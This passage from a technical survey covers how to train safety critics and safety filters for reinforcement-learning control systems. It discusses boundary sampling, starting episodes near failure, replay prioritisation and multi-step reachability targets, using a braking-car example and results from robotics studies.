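The exact safe set of this system is unknown, so the reference is also a learned network, with three layers, trained with 110,000 samples for 300,000 epochs. It is probably more accurate than the networks under test, but any error it shares with one arm raises that arm's overlap with it. The paper also reports that the learned filter kept a human driver on the track at speed in a real car, but these drives did not include a comparison of the two ways of sampling.

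### Using the samples in reinforcement learning

The racing networks did not learn by reinforcement learning. They learned by minimising the residual of a differential equation, which for a value function V(s, t) over a finite horizon is the size of

min{ ∂V/∂t + maxₐ ∇V · ṡ, ℓ(s) − V }

The exact value function makes this expression zero everywhere. Training picks a state and a time, computes the network's derivatives there and adjusts the weights to bring the expression closer to zero. (The racing version adds a term that lets the filter intervene more gradually.) A sample is just a point for checking the equation. It needs no recorded action, next state or replay buffer, because the known dynamics give the effect of every action. The single quadrotor run described earlier, in which uniform sampling failed completely, used the same kind of training.

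The claim that boundary samples would help a safety critic as much is therefore an inference. Both kinds of network have to represent the same boundary, and both can be wrong while their training error is small. Feng, Qiu and Bansal report value functions that are far from the true values despite a low residual loss. But a critic of the form Q(s, a) also needs suitable actions in its training samples, and its targets depend on its own estimates at the next states.

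A simulator that can be set to any state can supply the actions. Take the earlier car at 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare, and simulate a tenth of a second from this same state at each of five braking rates:

| Braking rate | True value of the next state |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | +0.05 |
| 1.5 m/s² | −0.07 |
| 1 m/s² | −0.20 |
| 0.5 m/s² | −0.32 |
| 0 | −0.45 |

One placed state yields one safe outcome and four in which failure is unavoidable, and together they show how hard the car has to brake. If the simulation continues from each next state under the best available policy until the car stops or fails, the targets come from simulated outcomes instead of a guess. For boundary trajectories, the maximum principle gives both the state and the safe action, so the designer only has to add the alternative actions.

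It must also be possible to set the simulator to the chosen state, and the state must be physically possible. Any pair of position and speed is a possible state for a car, but most combinations of joint angles, velocities and contact forces are impossible for a walking robot. Driving the system into danger from an ordinary start avoids this problem, because every state it reaches is physically possible in the simulator.

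## Starting episodes close to failure

Reinforcement learning usually runs in episodes. The designer chooses a distribution of starting states, and the policy and dynamics then determine which states enter the replay buffer. For the braking car, no action can raise V*, so no later state in an episode can have a higher V* than the starting state.

### What the starts change and what they leave alone

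V*(s) is the outcome of the best course of action from s, regardless of how the system reached s. In a deterministic system, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a transition has the same correct target however often it appears in the buffer. A table with one entry per state-action pair would converge to the same values from any starting distribution, as long as every pair kept recurring. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related result for policies, that the learned safe set equals the largest possible safe set if the initial states cover it.

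A network can't fit every state equally well. Training minimises the average squared error over the buffer, so frequent states count for more. Suppose a critic for the car can represent only functions of the form p − cv, with a single adjustable number c, and we fit it to exact values:

| Speeds in the data | Fitted c | Boundary at 2 m/s (true: 1 m) | Boundary at 5 m/s (true: 6.25 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
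| 0 to 3 m/s | 0.56 | 1.13 m | 2.81 m |
| 0 to 6 m/s | 1.13 | 2.25 m | 5.63 m |
| 4 to 6 m/s | 1.28 | 2.57 m | 6.41 m |

Training only on slow driving makes the critic place the safe-set boundary at 5 m/s more than three metres too close to the wall. Training only on episodes that start fast nearly corrects this, but makes the critic far too cautious at 2 m/s. Real networks are much more flexible than this critic, so the trade-off between errors at different speeds is smaller.

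Changing where episodes start can change the correct values if the critic's input omits something that affects safety. Suppose some cars have worn brakes, but the input includes only position and speed. Starting episodes from the scenes of earlier crashes then over-represents cars with worn brakes, so a given position and speed looks more dangerous than it is on average.

### Half a metre either side of the boundary

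To start the car near its boundary, we can draw a speed v between 0 and 6 m/s and a safety value V* between −0.5 and 0.5 m, set the position p = V* + v²/4, and discard positions behind the wall. Of these starts, about 21 per cent lie in the boundary band (half-width 0.1 m), compared with 2 per cent of uniform starts, and about 46 per cent are doomed.

The states recorded after the start depend on the policy. Suppose the car starts at 5 m/s, 6.3 m from the wall, where V* = 0.05. Under full braking, V* stays at 0.05 until the car stops 2.5 seconds later, so all 25 transitions start in the band. If the car draws a new braking rate between 0 and 2 m/s² every tenth of a second, the first step lowers V* by about 0.25 m on average and takes the car out of the band 70% of the time. Such a run includes about 1.4 band states on average, and the car typically hits the wall after 15 steps at around 3.5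 m/s.

Averaged over all starts at 5 m/s, full braking yields about five band states per episode and random braking about 0.5. But all of full braking's band states come from starts inside the band, since a car that starts with 0.3 m to spare keeps that margin. Full braking also records only the safe action, while random braking records unsafe choices and the failures that follow. Taking one random action and then braking fully combines the two approaches, much like the earlier trial of five braking rates from a single state.

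Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of policy on a similar problem, in which a point with limited acceleration has to stay between two walls. They drew starting positions and speeds uniformly, and from one start in twelve no policy could avoid hitting a wall. When they replaced the safety policy's trajectories in the replay buffer with filtered runs of the task policy, the share of safe episodes from feasible starts fell from 100 to 84 per cent. The 84 per cent is an average over three training runs, and the reported spread would match two perfect runs and one at about 52 per cent. In a second environment, a simulated car driving in circles, the share fell from 100 to 98 per cent. Losing the safety policy's data can evidently ruin a run, but three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

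### Getting a system into danger

If a walking robot starts in an impossible state, such as with a foot inside the floor, the simulator may throw it into the air, and the buffer records a fall that could never happen. Pushing the robot at the start of an episode avoids this. Zhang and colleagues pushed their humanoid in one of two tasks, and Chen and colleagues also perturbed theirs at random. Without a filter, Zhang and colleagues' robot stayed clear of the protected area in 80 per cent of ordinary walking episodes but only 22 per cent of those that began with a push.

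A starting state can also be physically possible but never occur in use. If the braking car never enters the room faster than 4 m/s, starting episodes at the boundary at 6 m/s teaches the critic correct values that the filter will never use. Fitting those values can still make the network less accurate at other states, as the last row of the table above illustrates.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, drove their system into danger from an ordinary start. They trained a safety critic in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator that can only reset a car to a standstill on the track. A stationary car is safe as long as it does nothing, so such starts teach the critic little. Each episode therefore has three phases:

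| Phase | Who drives | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | A trained racing policy, which tries to overtake in 60% of episodes | After a random time of up to 25 s, or sooner near an opponent or under heavy braking |
| Initialisation | The action with the lowest critic score (30% of episodes), random actions (30%), or a coin toss between them at every step (40%) | With probability 0.2 at each step where the critic's score is below 2 |
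| Training | The safety policy | On failure or after a long standstill |

The initialisation phase can end at heavy braking because a less skilled driver might brake too late there. To imitate such drivers, the throttle is fully open 40 per cent of the time during this phase. Only transitions from the training phase enter the replay buffer.

Training took more than three weeks for 12.8 million steps in a simulator that runs in real time, and the first two phases took up most of that time. In a study with 83 drivers, those assisted by the resulting filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. But Oh and colleagues did not train a critic from ordinary starts for comparison, so it is unknown how much the dangerous starts contributed.

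The critic was not accurate enough to protect the drivers by itself. In an earlier version, the filter searched all possible actions for the closest one to the driver's that the critic accepted, and Oh and colleagues found its safety unsatisfactory. They got their good results by searching only along the line between the driver's action and the safety policy's. One possible reason for the critic's inaccuracy is that the reckless actions of the initialisation phase never enter the buffer. The critic therefore learns how to recover from danger, but trains on few examples of the actions that lead to it.

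### When a wrong critic chooses the starts

The initialisation phase relies on the critic being trained, so the critic's errors can affect where episodes start. Suppose the braking car's critic outputs V* + 1.5, and the initialisation phase coasts at 5 m/s until that output falls below 0.5. Training would begin near the boundary if the critic were correct, but here the true value is already below −1 m when training begins, so every such episode starts well beyond the band.

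Choosing the action with the lowest score can cause the opposite problem. If the critic underrates full braking, the supposedly adversarial driver brakes, and the car stays as safe as it was. Random actions avoid this second problem but not the first, because Oh and colleagues' random scheme also uses the critic's score to decide when to stop. Ending some initialisation phases at a random time would give the critic at least a few starting states that were not selected using its own scores.

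### Starts from a verifier's counterexamples

A verifier can find dangerous starts without relying on a critic. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses one to repair decision-tree policies, which choose actions through a series of threshold tests. The verifier computes step by step which states the policy can reach from the usual starting region, and stops at the first set that violates the safety constraint. One policy in the paper failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts.

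The violating states are poor starting points because the failure has already happened, so VESPA traces them back through the recorded actions for a fixed number of steps, called the look-back. Training then draws half of its starts from the resulting regions, with each region equally likely regardless of size, and the other half from the usual distribution. The current policy is certain to fail from these regions, but a better policy may avoid failure.

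The right look-back depends on when the mistake occurred. Suppose a policy for the braking car coasts at 5 m/s and brakes fully only from 5 m. The car is past the wall 14 steps later. A look-back of ten steps starts the car at 3.16 m and 4.2 m/s, where it can no longer stop in time (V* = −1.25). The start is not safe until the look-back reaches 17 steps, which puts the car at 6.5 m. Improving the policy requires the longer look-back. A critic can use both starts, since the unsafe one is a short way from a measured failure and the safe one is where braking can still prevent a crash, so it would make sense to draw the look-back from a range.

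König and colleagues tested the effect of the starts alone with a control that used the same procedure and settings but drew every start from the usual distribution. On a cart balancing a pole, with a look-back of ten steps, the original policies were verified safe for 64 steps on average. With counterexample starts, this rose to at least 85 steps after two rounds of training, while the control took ten rounds to reach that level. The final averages were at least 93 steps with counterexample starts and at least 85 for the control. These figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexample starts and in 26 of the control runs.

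Their second task is weaker evidence about starting near failure. A car had to build up enough momentum to climb a hill, and 53 of 60 runs ended with a verified policy, against 46 for the control. But failure there means not reaching the goal in time, and the look-back of 200 steps led back to the usual starting region. In both tasks, König and colleagues measured the policy and discarded the old critic before each round, so their results support near-failure starts for repairing a policy, but only indirectly for training a safety critic.

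### Starts inside a known safe set

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, excluded starting states from which failure is unavoidable. They assume that a control invariant set, a set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever, is available. Each training episode starts from a random state in this set. If an action takes the system outside the set, the learner receives a penalty, and the simulator restores the previous state so that the learner can try again.

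They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, concentration and temperature, for which they had computed the largest such set. After 10,000 training episodes, policies trained with knowledge of the set failed to stay inside it in 8.4 per cent of test episodes, compared with 34.3 per cent for policies trained without it. After 50,000 episodes, the rates were 4.8 and 14.6 per cent. The two groups differed in their starts, penalty and restoration rule, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the starts.

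Bo and colleagues argue that starting episodes outside the largest safe set teaches a policy little, because no action can bring the system back. A safety critic still has to be trained on those states, since it must assign them negative values. If the designer already knows the largest safe set, they can supply the labels directly. If the known set is smaller, some states outside it are safe, and a penalty for leaving it teaches the learner the edge of the known set instead of the true boundary.

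Restoring the state on exit is attractive for training a critic because random actions then produce boundary data. At 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare, nine out of ten random braking rates would make failure unavoidable. With restoration, the car tries about ten rates from the same state before it moves on, and the buffer records which ones keep it safe. But each accepted action typically uses about half of the remaining margin, so the number of attempts soon reaches the hundreds, and the designer has to limit them.

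The buffer must store the state that the action led to. If the car coasts out of the safe set from 6.3 m and the code records the restored state as the next one, the undiscounted target for coasting is min{6.3, 0.05} = 0.05, and the critic learns that coasting is safe. An ordinary learner can still learn from a separate penalty that coasting was a mistake, but a reachability critic learns only from failure margins and next states. Even when the buffer stores the correct next state, no transition starts beyond the boundary, so the critic's value there remains a guess unless the designer labels it or lets some episodes continue to failure.

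### Too many doomed starts, too few ordinary ones

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on whichever start is currently worst fails because that start is usually one no policy can save, such as a car at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. All policies do equally badly from there, so training gives no reason to prefer one over another.

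Their method mixes three groups of starts. Some come from the usual distribution. An exploration group contains starts that a classifier currently considers hopeless, and a rehearsal group contains starts that an earlier policy solved but the current one handles badly. The classifier has to cope with one-sided evidence. In a deterministic system, a single safe run proves that a start is feasible, but a failed run may only reflect a poor policy. They therefore train it on a mixture, with a share α drawn from a record of solved starts and the rest from the current policy's runs. If both sources contain a solved start equally often, the ideal classifier gives it a score of

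1 − (1 − s)(1 − α)

where s is the current policy's chance of staying safe from it. With α = 0.9, a solved start that the policy now always fails still scores 0.9, whereas with α = 0.5 it would score only 0.5. A doomed start scores 0 either way.

On a simulated hopping robot, the method eventually spent a third of its samples on a small gap between two platforms, which the robot learned to survive. In a driving task, the policy solved far fewer difficult starts when the exploration group was removed. Removing the rehearsal group had less effect on difficult starts, but the policy lost more of the easy ones, and training became unstable in another task.

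So and colleagues used their exploration group to train policies, and it would need a change to suit a critic. Once the braking car's policy is perfect, only doomed starts remain unsolved, so exploration draws from the doomed 30 per cent of the rectangle. Only 3 per cent of those states lie within 10 cm of the boundary. In most of the others the car is far beyond saving, so a designer would do better to favour doomed starts whose estimated value is close to zero.

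Starting episodes near failure can also leave out ordinary driving. If every episode of the braking car starts within half a metre of the boundary, states with V* above 0.5, which make up 65 per cent of the rectangle, never appear. The critic has to extrapolate to those states, and if it underestimates their values, the filter will keep interrupting safe driving. Taking half of the starts uniformly from the rectangle restores these states and still puts 11 per cent of all starts in the band.

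Even an equal mixture may not prevent all the damage. In König and colleagues' cart experiment, the average score on the original balancing task fell from 496 to 423 with counterexample starts, but only to 477 in the control. They suggest the training episodes were too short for the task, but episodes were the same length in both versions, so the starts probably account for some of the difference.

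### When the hardware cannot be reset

A person often has to carry a real robot to its next starting state. In *Back to Base*, Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025) use a safety filter that also returns the system to a chosen reset region by the end of the episode. The filter is based on a reach-avoid value, which is positive where the system can still avoid failure and end the episode in that region. The filter changes the learner's actions only as much as needed to keep both possible.

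The reach-avoid filter was tested on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole without entering certain positions and angles. At the end of each 15-second episode, the cart had to be back in a given place with the pole hanging almost still. An unfiltered learner violated the constraints in 99.4 per cent of training episodes. The rate was 0.56 per cent with a filter designed only to avoid failure and 0.07 per cent with the reach-avoid filter. With the reach-avoid filter, it fell to zero when each episode continued from where the last one ended. Over the first ten seconds, the filtered learners earned about as much reward as the unfiltered one.

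Begzadić and colleagues computed the value function in advance from known dynamics with four state variables. Someone training a safety critic usually lacks such a value function and would have to start with a cautious estimate. The method also restricts coverage. As time runs out, the filter confines the system to states closer and closer to the reset region, so the system can explore distant parts of the boundary only early in an episode. Like any working filter, it also yields no data from beyond the boundary.

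Without a simulator, collecting those data requires real failures. If we started a real car a thousand times from the half-metre strip, about 460 starts would end in a collision at up to 1.4 m/s, even under full braking. With random braking, most of the others would also end in a collision.

The car can fail without a crash if we mark a line on the floor 2 m before the wall, measure p from the line, and count crossing it as failure. If full braking stops the car less than 2 m past the line, the car doesn't reach the wall. The recordings are also valid for the real wall, because the car brakes the same way wherever the wall stands. A harmless substitute for a robot's fall is harder to find. A harness can catch the robot, but once it pulls tight it changes how the robot moves, in the states where accurate data is needed to train the critic.

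## Choosing which stored transitions to learn from

Failures of real systems are costly, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each recorded failure. Most training code samples transitions uniformly from the replay buffer, which gives rare ones little influence on the critic. Sampling rare transitions more often can correct this imbalance, but it doesn't add coverage in regions where the buffer has no transitions.

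### Repeating the same 500 transitions

Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 transitions, of which 500 start in the boundary band. A batch of 256 sampled uniformly contains 1.3 of these on average. If we instead reserve a quarter of each batch for the band (stratified replay), each batch contains 64 band transitions, so training uses each one 50 times as often as under uniform sampling. Training still draws each of the other transitions about three quarters as often as before.

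The risk is overfitting. Over 100,000 updates, training now uses each band transition 12,800 times instead of 256, and a network can memorise 500 targets without getting the states between them right. The 500 transitions might also come from only 20 emergency stops, each with a single safety value, because a stop from 5 m/s can stay in the band for 25 steps. Twenty stops may be enough for the car, whose boundary is a short, smooth curve. But the boundary of the six-variable system described earlier passes through about 100,000 cells, and 500 transitions can start in at most half a per cent of them. To detect memorisation, we have to hold back whole episodes from training, because neighbouring transitions within an episode are nearly identical.

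### Priority by error

The best-known alternative to uniform replay comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. It favours transitions with a large temporal-difference error, which is another name for the residual. Each transition i has a priority

pᵢ = |residualᵢ| + ε

where the small constant ε ensures that every transition keeps some chance of selection. The probability of drawing it is

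P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

With α = 0, sampling is uniform. With α = 0.6, training draws a transition with ten times the priority four times as often.

Such a scheme can bias the critic when outcomes are random. Suppose the car's brakes slip for a tenth of a second in one step out of ten. From 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare, full braking then leads to a safety value of 0.05 nine times out of ten and −0.45 once, so the average target is zero. If training draws the slips five times as often as the other steps, the average falls to −0.13. To compensate, the method multiplies each transition's contribution to the update by an importance weight

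wᵢ = ( 1 / (N · P(i)) )^β

where N is the number of stored transitions. With β = 1, the weights remove the bias completely, but they would also undo the emphasis in stratified replay. Training would draw each band transition 50 times as often and give it a fiftieth of the weight, so on average the network would minimise the same loss as under uniform sampling. The bias does not arise in a deterministic simulator, so a designer who wants a closer fit near the boundary can leave the weights out.

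Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) later found that it propagated values faster when they were stored in a table, but that with neural networks no variant consistently beat uniform replay on control tasks. Updating a network at one state also changes its output at similar states, so concentrating updates on a few transitions can make value estimates less accurate at other states. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) describes the success of prioritised replay as limited and notes that most algorithms still sample uniformly.

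A more basic problem for a safety critic is that prioritising by error misses unsafe states that the critic wrongly rates as safe if they leave no residual. Prioritising by error is more useful once a correction has begun. When the value of one state changes, the residual at the states leading to it becomes nonzero, and favouring those states carries the change backwards. But the algorithm recalculates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, so the transitions leading to the changed state keep their old, low priorities until they are drawn. Drawing part of each batch uniformly shortens this delay.

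### What other rules would select

Instead of the residual, we could base the priority on how close the critic's score is to zero, how soon a recorded failure followed, or whether the episode ended in failure at all. To compare these rules, suppose the car's critic scores everything 0.5 m too high. The buffer contains these four transitions under full braking, with residuals for the undiscounted target:

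| Starting state | True value | Critic's score | Size of residual | Steps to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 1 m/s | 9.75 | 10.25 | 0.25 | stops safely |
| 6.3 m, 5 m/s | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | stops safely |
| 5.85 m, 5 m/s | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.4 m, 5 m/s | −5.85 | −5.35 | 0 | 1 |

Only the state at 5.85 m is a false safe. Prioritising by error favours the slow car at 10 m, where the error is harmless. Prioritising by closeness to failure favours the car at 0.4 m, which the critic already classifies correctly. Favouring failed episodes gives the states at 5.85 m and 0.4 m the same priority. Prioritising by |V| picks the false safe, but only because the critic's error is about the same size as the true value. With an error of 1.5 m, it would pick states 1.5 m beyond the boundary, as sampling around the critic's estimate did.

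One useful approach is to look for transitions that the critic scores as positive but that come from failed episodes. Either the critic is wrong or the recorded actions were poor, and a simulation under the current safety policy can often show which. For instance, when the car coasted into the wall from 10 m at 4 m/s, 15 of the 25 transitions started from safe states.

Sampling the state at 5.85 m more often would not correct its score, because its one-step target already equals that score, as in the misplaced band described earlier.

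### Separate buffers for failures

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers. Their critic estimates whether a simulated four-legged robot will complete the next H steps without failing. As the walking policy improves, failures become rare, and a critic trained on a single buffer could get worse at predicting them. Ju and colleagues therefore draw only 20 per cent of each batch from the safe buffer and the rest from the unsafe one, so a batch of 256 contains 205 unsafe transitions however rarely the robot falls.

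Fixing the proportions also changes what the critic's output means. Suppose 2 per cent of all recorded states are unsafe, and training raises their share to 80 per cent. This multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.98 / 0.02) = 196

A state from which one run in a hundred fails would then get a predicted failure probability of 66 per cent. States whose outcome never varies keep the correct label. Overestimating the probability of failure is cautious, but a user who sets a threshold on the output has to allow for it.

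Within the unsafe buffer, Ju and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.95ⁿ for a state n steps before the failure, because labels are more reliable when the failure is close. This puts the least weight on the states that matter most for locating the boundary. A doomed car under full braking reaches the wall after

v/2 − √(−V*)

seconds, so at a given speed the states closest to the boundary take longest to fail. At 5 m/s and V* = −0.1, failure comes at step 22, and the weight is 0.32. A short horizon is worse still, since with H = 5 the label for this state would be safe. Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps and found 25, or half a second, the best compromise, although their list of settings gives 5. Longer horizons made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

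Ju and colleagues did not test the separate buffers in isolation. They compared their critic with a fall predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. Under strong pushes, the critic misclassified unsafe episodes as safe 8 per cent of the time on flat ground and 18 per cent on uneven ground, against 17 and 25 per cent for the fall predictor. The two also differed in their labels and loss functions, and Ju and colleagues combined five networks. Their reported accuracy of about 62 per cent on flat ground is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates.

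*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and discards the oldest data first. When an episode ends, the method labels each state with the number of steps to the next failure, up to a limit of 40 or 80. A network learns to predict the distribution of this number, and the task policy receives the prediction as an extra input. The buffer drops old entries because labels from a very different policy are no longer relevant. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, the extra input reduced failures during training from about 6,700 to 4,800 for one standard algorithm.

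In Mani and colleagues' ablations, recent data from several policies worked better than data from the current policy alone. The older recordings cover more of the state space, and the predictions change less with each policy update. On a driving task, longer horizons helped up to about 50 steps, as did finer divisions of the step count. They acknowledge that the labels miss distant dangers. A robot entering a long one-way track towards an unsafe state looks safe because the failure is still many steps away. The doomed car far from the wall looks safe for the same reason.

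A label such as "failed within 25 steps" describes the policy that collected the transition, so it becomes outdated as the policy changes. One-step targets with a maximum over next actions do not have this problem.

### Keeping transitions connected

Keeping only selected transitions in the buffer can create new gaps in coverage. Suppose we keep the 500 band transitions and discard everything around them. Their targets depend on the critic's estimates at the next states, but few of those states are now the start of any stored transition. Training no longer directly updates the values of most of them, and these values drift as updates at other states change the network. Panahi and colleagues call targets that depend on such values unanchored targets.

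An experiment on a simulated pinball game, with ordinary rewards and a fixed policy, compared two ways of keeping about 100 of 1,000 recorded transitions. One kept isolated single steps, and the other kept a chain of ten-step jumps, each starting where the previous one ended. Both versions bootstrapped from the same states. After initial training on the full data, the network using the chain learned the correct values at these states, while the one using isolated transitions diverged. Across pinball and 12 Atari games, chains combined with a small buffer of recent data matched a standard buffer that needed 10 to 50 times as much storage.

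Capping a safety critic's targets at the failure margin does not prevent them from having the wrong sign, so it is safer to store whole stretches of an episode, from the band to the failure or the safe stop. To save space, each ten-step entry could hold the first state and action, the lowest margin over the ten steps, and the last state.

### Weighting the loss

Instead of drawing certain transitions more often, we can give their errors more weight. In the last phase of each training stage, Feng and colleagues compare the critic's score V with a target G from a simulated run under the learned policy. They multiply the squared error by

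1 + c if V > 0 and G < 0, and by 1 otherwise

The constant c, whose size the paper does not state, makes false safes more expensive than other errors.

Suppose a network cannot distinguish four similar states, and the simulated outcomes are +0.5 m for three of them and −0.3 m for the fourth. Ordinary squared error gives all four a score of 0.3, which makes the fourth a false safe. With c = 1 the score falls to 0.18, and with c = 4 it falls to zero. A larger c doesn't lower it further, because the extra weight applies only while the score is positive. The method can remove a false safe without making the critic much too cautious, but it does not add a safety margin.

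When Feng and colleagues removed the extra weight, the success rate on the blocked road fell from 99.7 to 85.5 per cent. Only using a single network for the whole horizon and omitting the final phase lowered the rate more, with the omission lowering it to 65.6 per cent. These figures measure how often the policy brought both cars to their goals from ordinary starts, not how many states the critic classified as safe when failure was already unavoidable.

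The extra weight applies only if G is negative, so the simulated run must reach the failure or end in a state that the critic already scores as unsafe. For the car at 5.85 m and 5 m/s, the one-step target is +0.10, and no value of c would change that result. A 19-step run reaches the wall and gives a negative target.

### Targets that span many steps

Chen and colleagues build such targets from recordings, using a method they call λ-Reachability. For each target, they draw a random number of steps n and take the lowest recorded margin over those steps. With positive values meaning safe, the target is

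y = min{ ℓ(sₜ), ℓ(sₜ₊₁), …, ℓ(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b }

The probability of n = k is (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so the average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. The last term, b, is the critic's estimate V(sₜ₊ₙ) with probability δⁿ. Otherwise b is a number larger than any margin, so it drops out of the minimum and the target consists only of measurements. With λ = 0, the average target is

(1 − δ) ℓ(sₜ) + δ min{ ℓ(sₜ), V(sₜ₊₁) }

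which is the ordinary discounted target with γ = δ.

The backup is a contraction if δ is below 1, and its contraction factor is the average of δⁿ:

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

With both parameters at 0.99, this factor is 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the one-step target. If a backup changes no value by more than a centimetre, the bound quoted earlier limits the remaining error to two centimetres, compared with a metre for the one-step target.

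The result is still slightly optimistic, because some targets ignore everything after step n. Under full braking the car's margin only falls, so we can calculate the size of the bias. The value equals the average margin at a randomly chosen future step. With ordinary discounting at 0.99, that step is 99 steps away on average. With λ-Reachability, the delay is the sum of two independent ones, which average δ/(1 − δ) and λ/(1 − λ) steps, or 198 in total. The comfortable early margins therefore count for much less:

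| Target | Contraction factor | Value at 5 m and 5 m/s | Apparent boundary at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.73 | 5.73 m |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.78 | 5.78 m |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 | 0.50 | −1.22 | 6.22 m |
| Exact | – | −1.25 | 6.25 m |

Lowering δ speeds up convergence but brings back most of the bias. For any fixed δ, the bias disappears as λ approaches 1, so a designer can raise λ to improve accuracy without losing the contraction.

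Long targets matter most near the boundary because doomed states there take the longest to fail. For the doomed car at 5 m/s with V* = −0.1, the first negative margin comes at step 22. With λ = 0.99, 80 per cent of the targets for this state include that margin, compared with 32 per cent for λ = 0.95 and about one in four million for λ = 0.5. With one-step targets, the information would have to pass through 22 successive estimates.

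### The humanoid experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in three tasks: balancing on flat ground, balancing on slopes and stairs, and avoiding light balls launched at it at 3 to 6 m/s. Balancing meant keeping the base of the robot's body above 20 cm and tilted no more than 45 degrees. Each episode began with a disturbance that drove the robot towards danger, so the recordings contained failures.

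With λ = 0.99, the λ-Reachability critic classified 0.2 per cent of the states leading to failure as safe on flat ground, 6.5 per cent on rough ground and 6.1 per cent in the ball task. The one-step discounted critic's rates were 49 to 60 per cent, as reported earlier. On average, its first warning came when only 22 or 23 per cent of the time from the start of the episode to the failure remained, compared with 98 per cent or more for λ-Reachability.

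Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the rate of false safes from 0.2% to 18% on flat ground and from 6% to 22% in the ball task. Limiting n to 50 steps instead of 200 made little difference, probably because most failures came within 50 steps.

Short training may account for part of the gap. Each simulated critic received 2,000 updates of 256 samples, a total of 512,000 samples from two million stored transitions. Estimates at later states came from a slowly changing copy of the network, which moved 5 per cent of the way towards the current network every ten updates. At that rate the copy is replaced only about ten times over during training, so one-step targets can pass information back over roughly ten transitions, not counting what the network generalises. The experiment shows that λ-Reachability learns much faster, but not how good the one-step critic would become with longer training.

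Chen and colleagues trained critics in simulation for 10,000 updates, then tested them on recordings of a real robot being pushed or having balls thrown at it. The λ-Reachability critic's rate of false safes was 20 per cent for balance and 31 per cent for the balls, against 45 and 72 per cent for the discounted critic. But in this test the λ-Reachability critic also had extra loss terms, including one for the sign of the value. A version with λ = 0, apparently trained with the same terms, had rates of 32 and 54 per cent, so longer targets explain only part of the improvement. The lowest rate for balance, 19 per cent, came with λ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make distant outcomes harder to predict, and recommend an average n close to the usual time to failure.

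Their critics initially predict safety, which is meant to stop an unfounded prediction of danger from spreading backwards through the minimum. For the same reason, they use the safer of two networks' estimates at a later state. Both choices are reasonable when the recordings include failures that can correct a false prediction of safety.

### When the recorded actions were poor

Chen and colleagues estimate the value of the policy that produced the recordings. A critic for V* has to evaluate the best possible actions instead, so long targets from old recordings can be far too low. For example, when the car coasts to the wall from 10 m away at 4 m/s, a target spanning the whole recording is 0 m, although full braking would have left 6 m to spare.

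Panahi and colleagues describe the same pessimistic bias for ordinary rewards and counter it with an expectile loss. It multiplies the squared error by τ when the target is above the critic's output and by 1 − τ when it is below. If half the recordings from this state end with a target of 6 m and half with 0 m, ordinary squared error gives 3 m. With τ = 0.9, the output u satisfies

0.9 × (6 − u) = 0.1 × u

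which gives 5.4 m. This asymmetry is the reverse of the extra weight on false safes. It makes sense in a deterministic system, where the best recorded outcome is one the car can repeat. If the runs differed because the brakes slipped in half of them, 5.4 m would be dangerously optimistic.

With a simulator, we can avoid the choice by generating new runs under the current safety policy, as Feng and colleagues do. If we have only recordings, we can use long targets where the recorded actions follow the safety policy, and cut them off at the first action that the critic scores clearly below the best alternative. In the coasting example, the cutoff comes at the first step, so the target relies on the critic's own estimate. Long targets therefore still require some recordings in which the system took the best available actions to avoid the failure and failed anyway.

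## Treating unvisited states and actions as unsafe

Any sampling method will miss some states and actions, but the network still outputs scores for them. Pessimistic training treats these states and actions as unsafe instead of relying on the network's guesses. It is hard to lower the right scores without also classifying too many safe states as unsafe.

### Lowering the scores of unrecorded actions

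Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. They add a penalty to the usual squared error. If we flip their sign so that a higher score means safer, the loss is

½ · mean of (Q(s, a) − y)² + α · ( mean of Q(s, ã) − mean of Q(s, a) )

Here s and a come from the replay buffer, y is the training target, and ã is an action that the current policy proposes in s. The second term pushes down the scores of proposed actions and pushes up those of recorded ones. In a table of values, the two terms balance at

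Q(s, a) = y − α ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and β(a|s) is the share of a among the buffer's actions in s. An action that the policy favours but the buffer rarely contains therefore loses the most. If the buffer doesn't contain it at all, no squared error holds its score up, and the score keeps falling until the network's fit to similar actions stops it.

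During training, the policy draws a new action whenever the critic rates one as too risky. On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. The closest comparison, a safety critic that used an ensemble instead of the penalty, also ended with almost no failures but took longer to reach that level. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the conservative critic allowed quite a few failures early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the network's initial errors.

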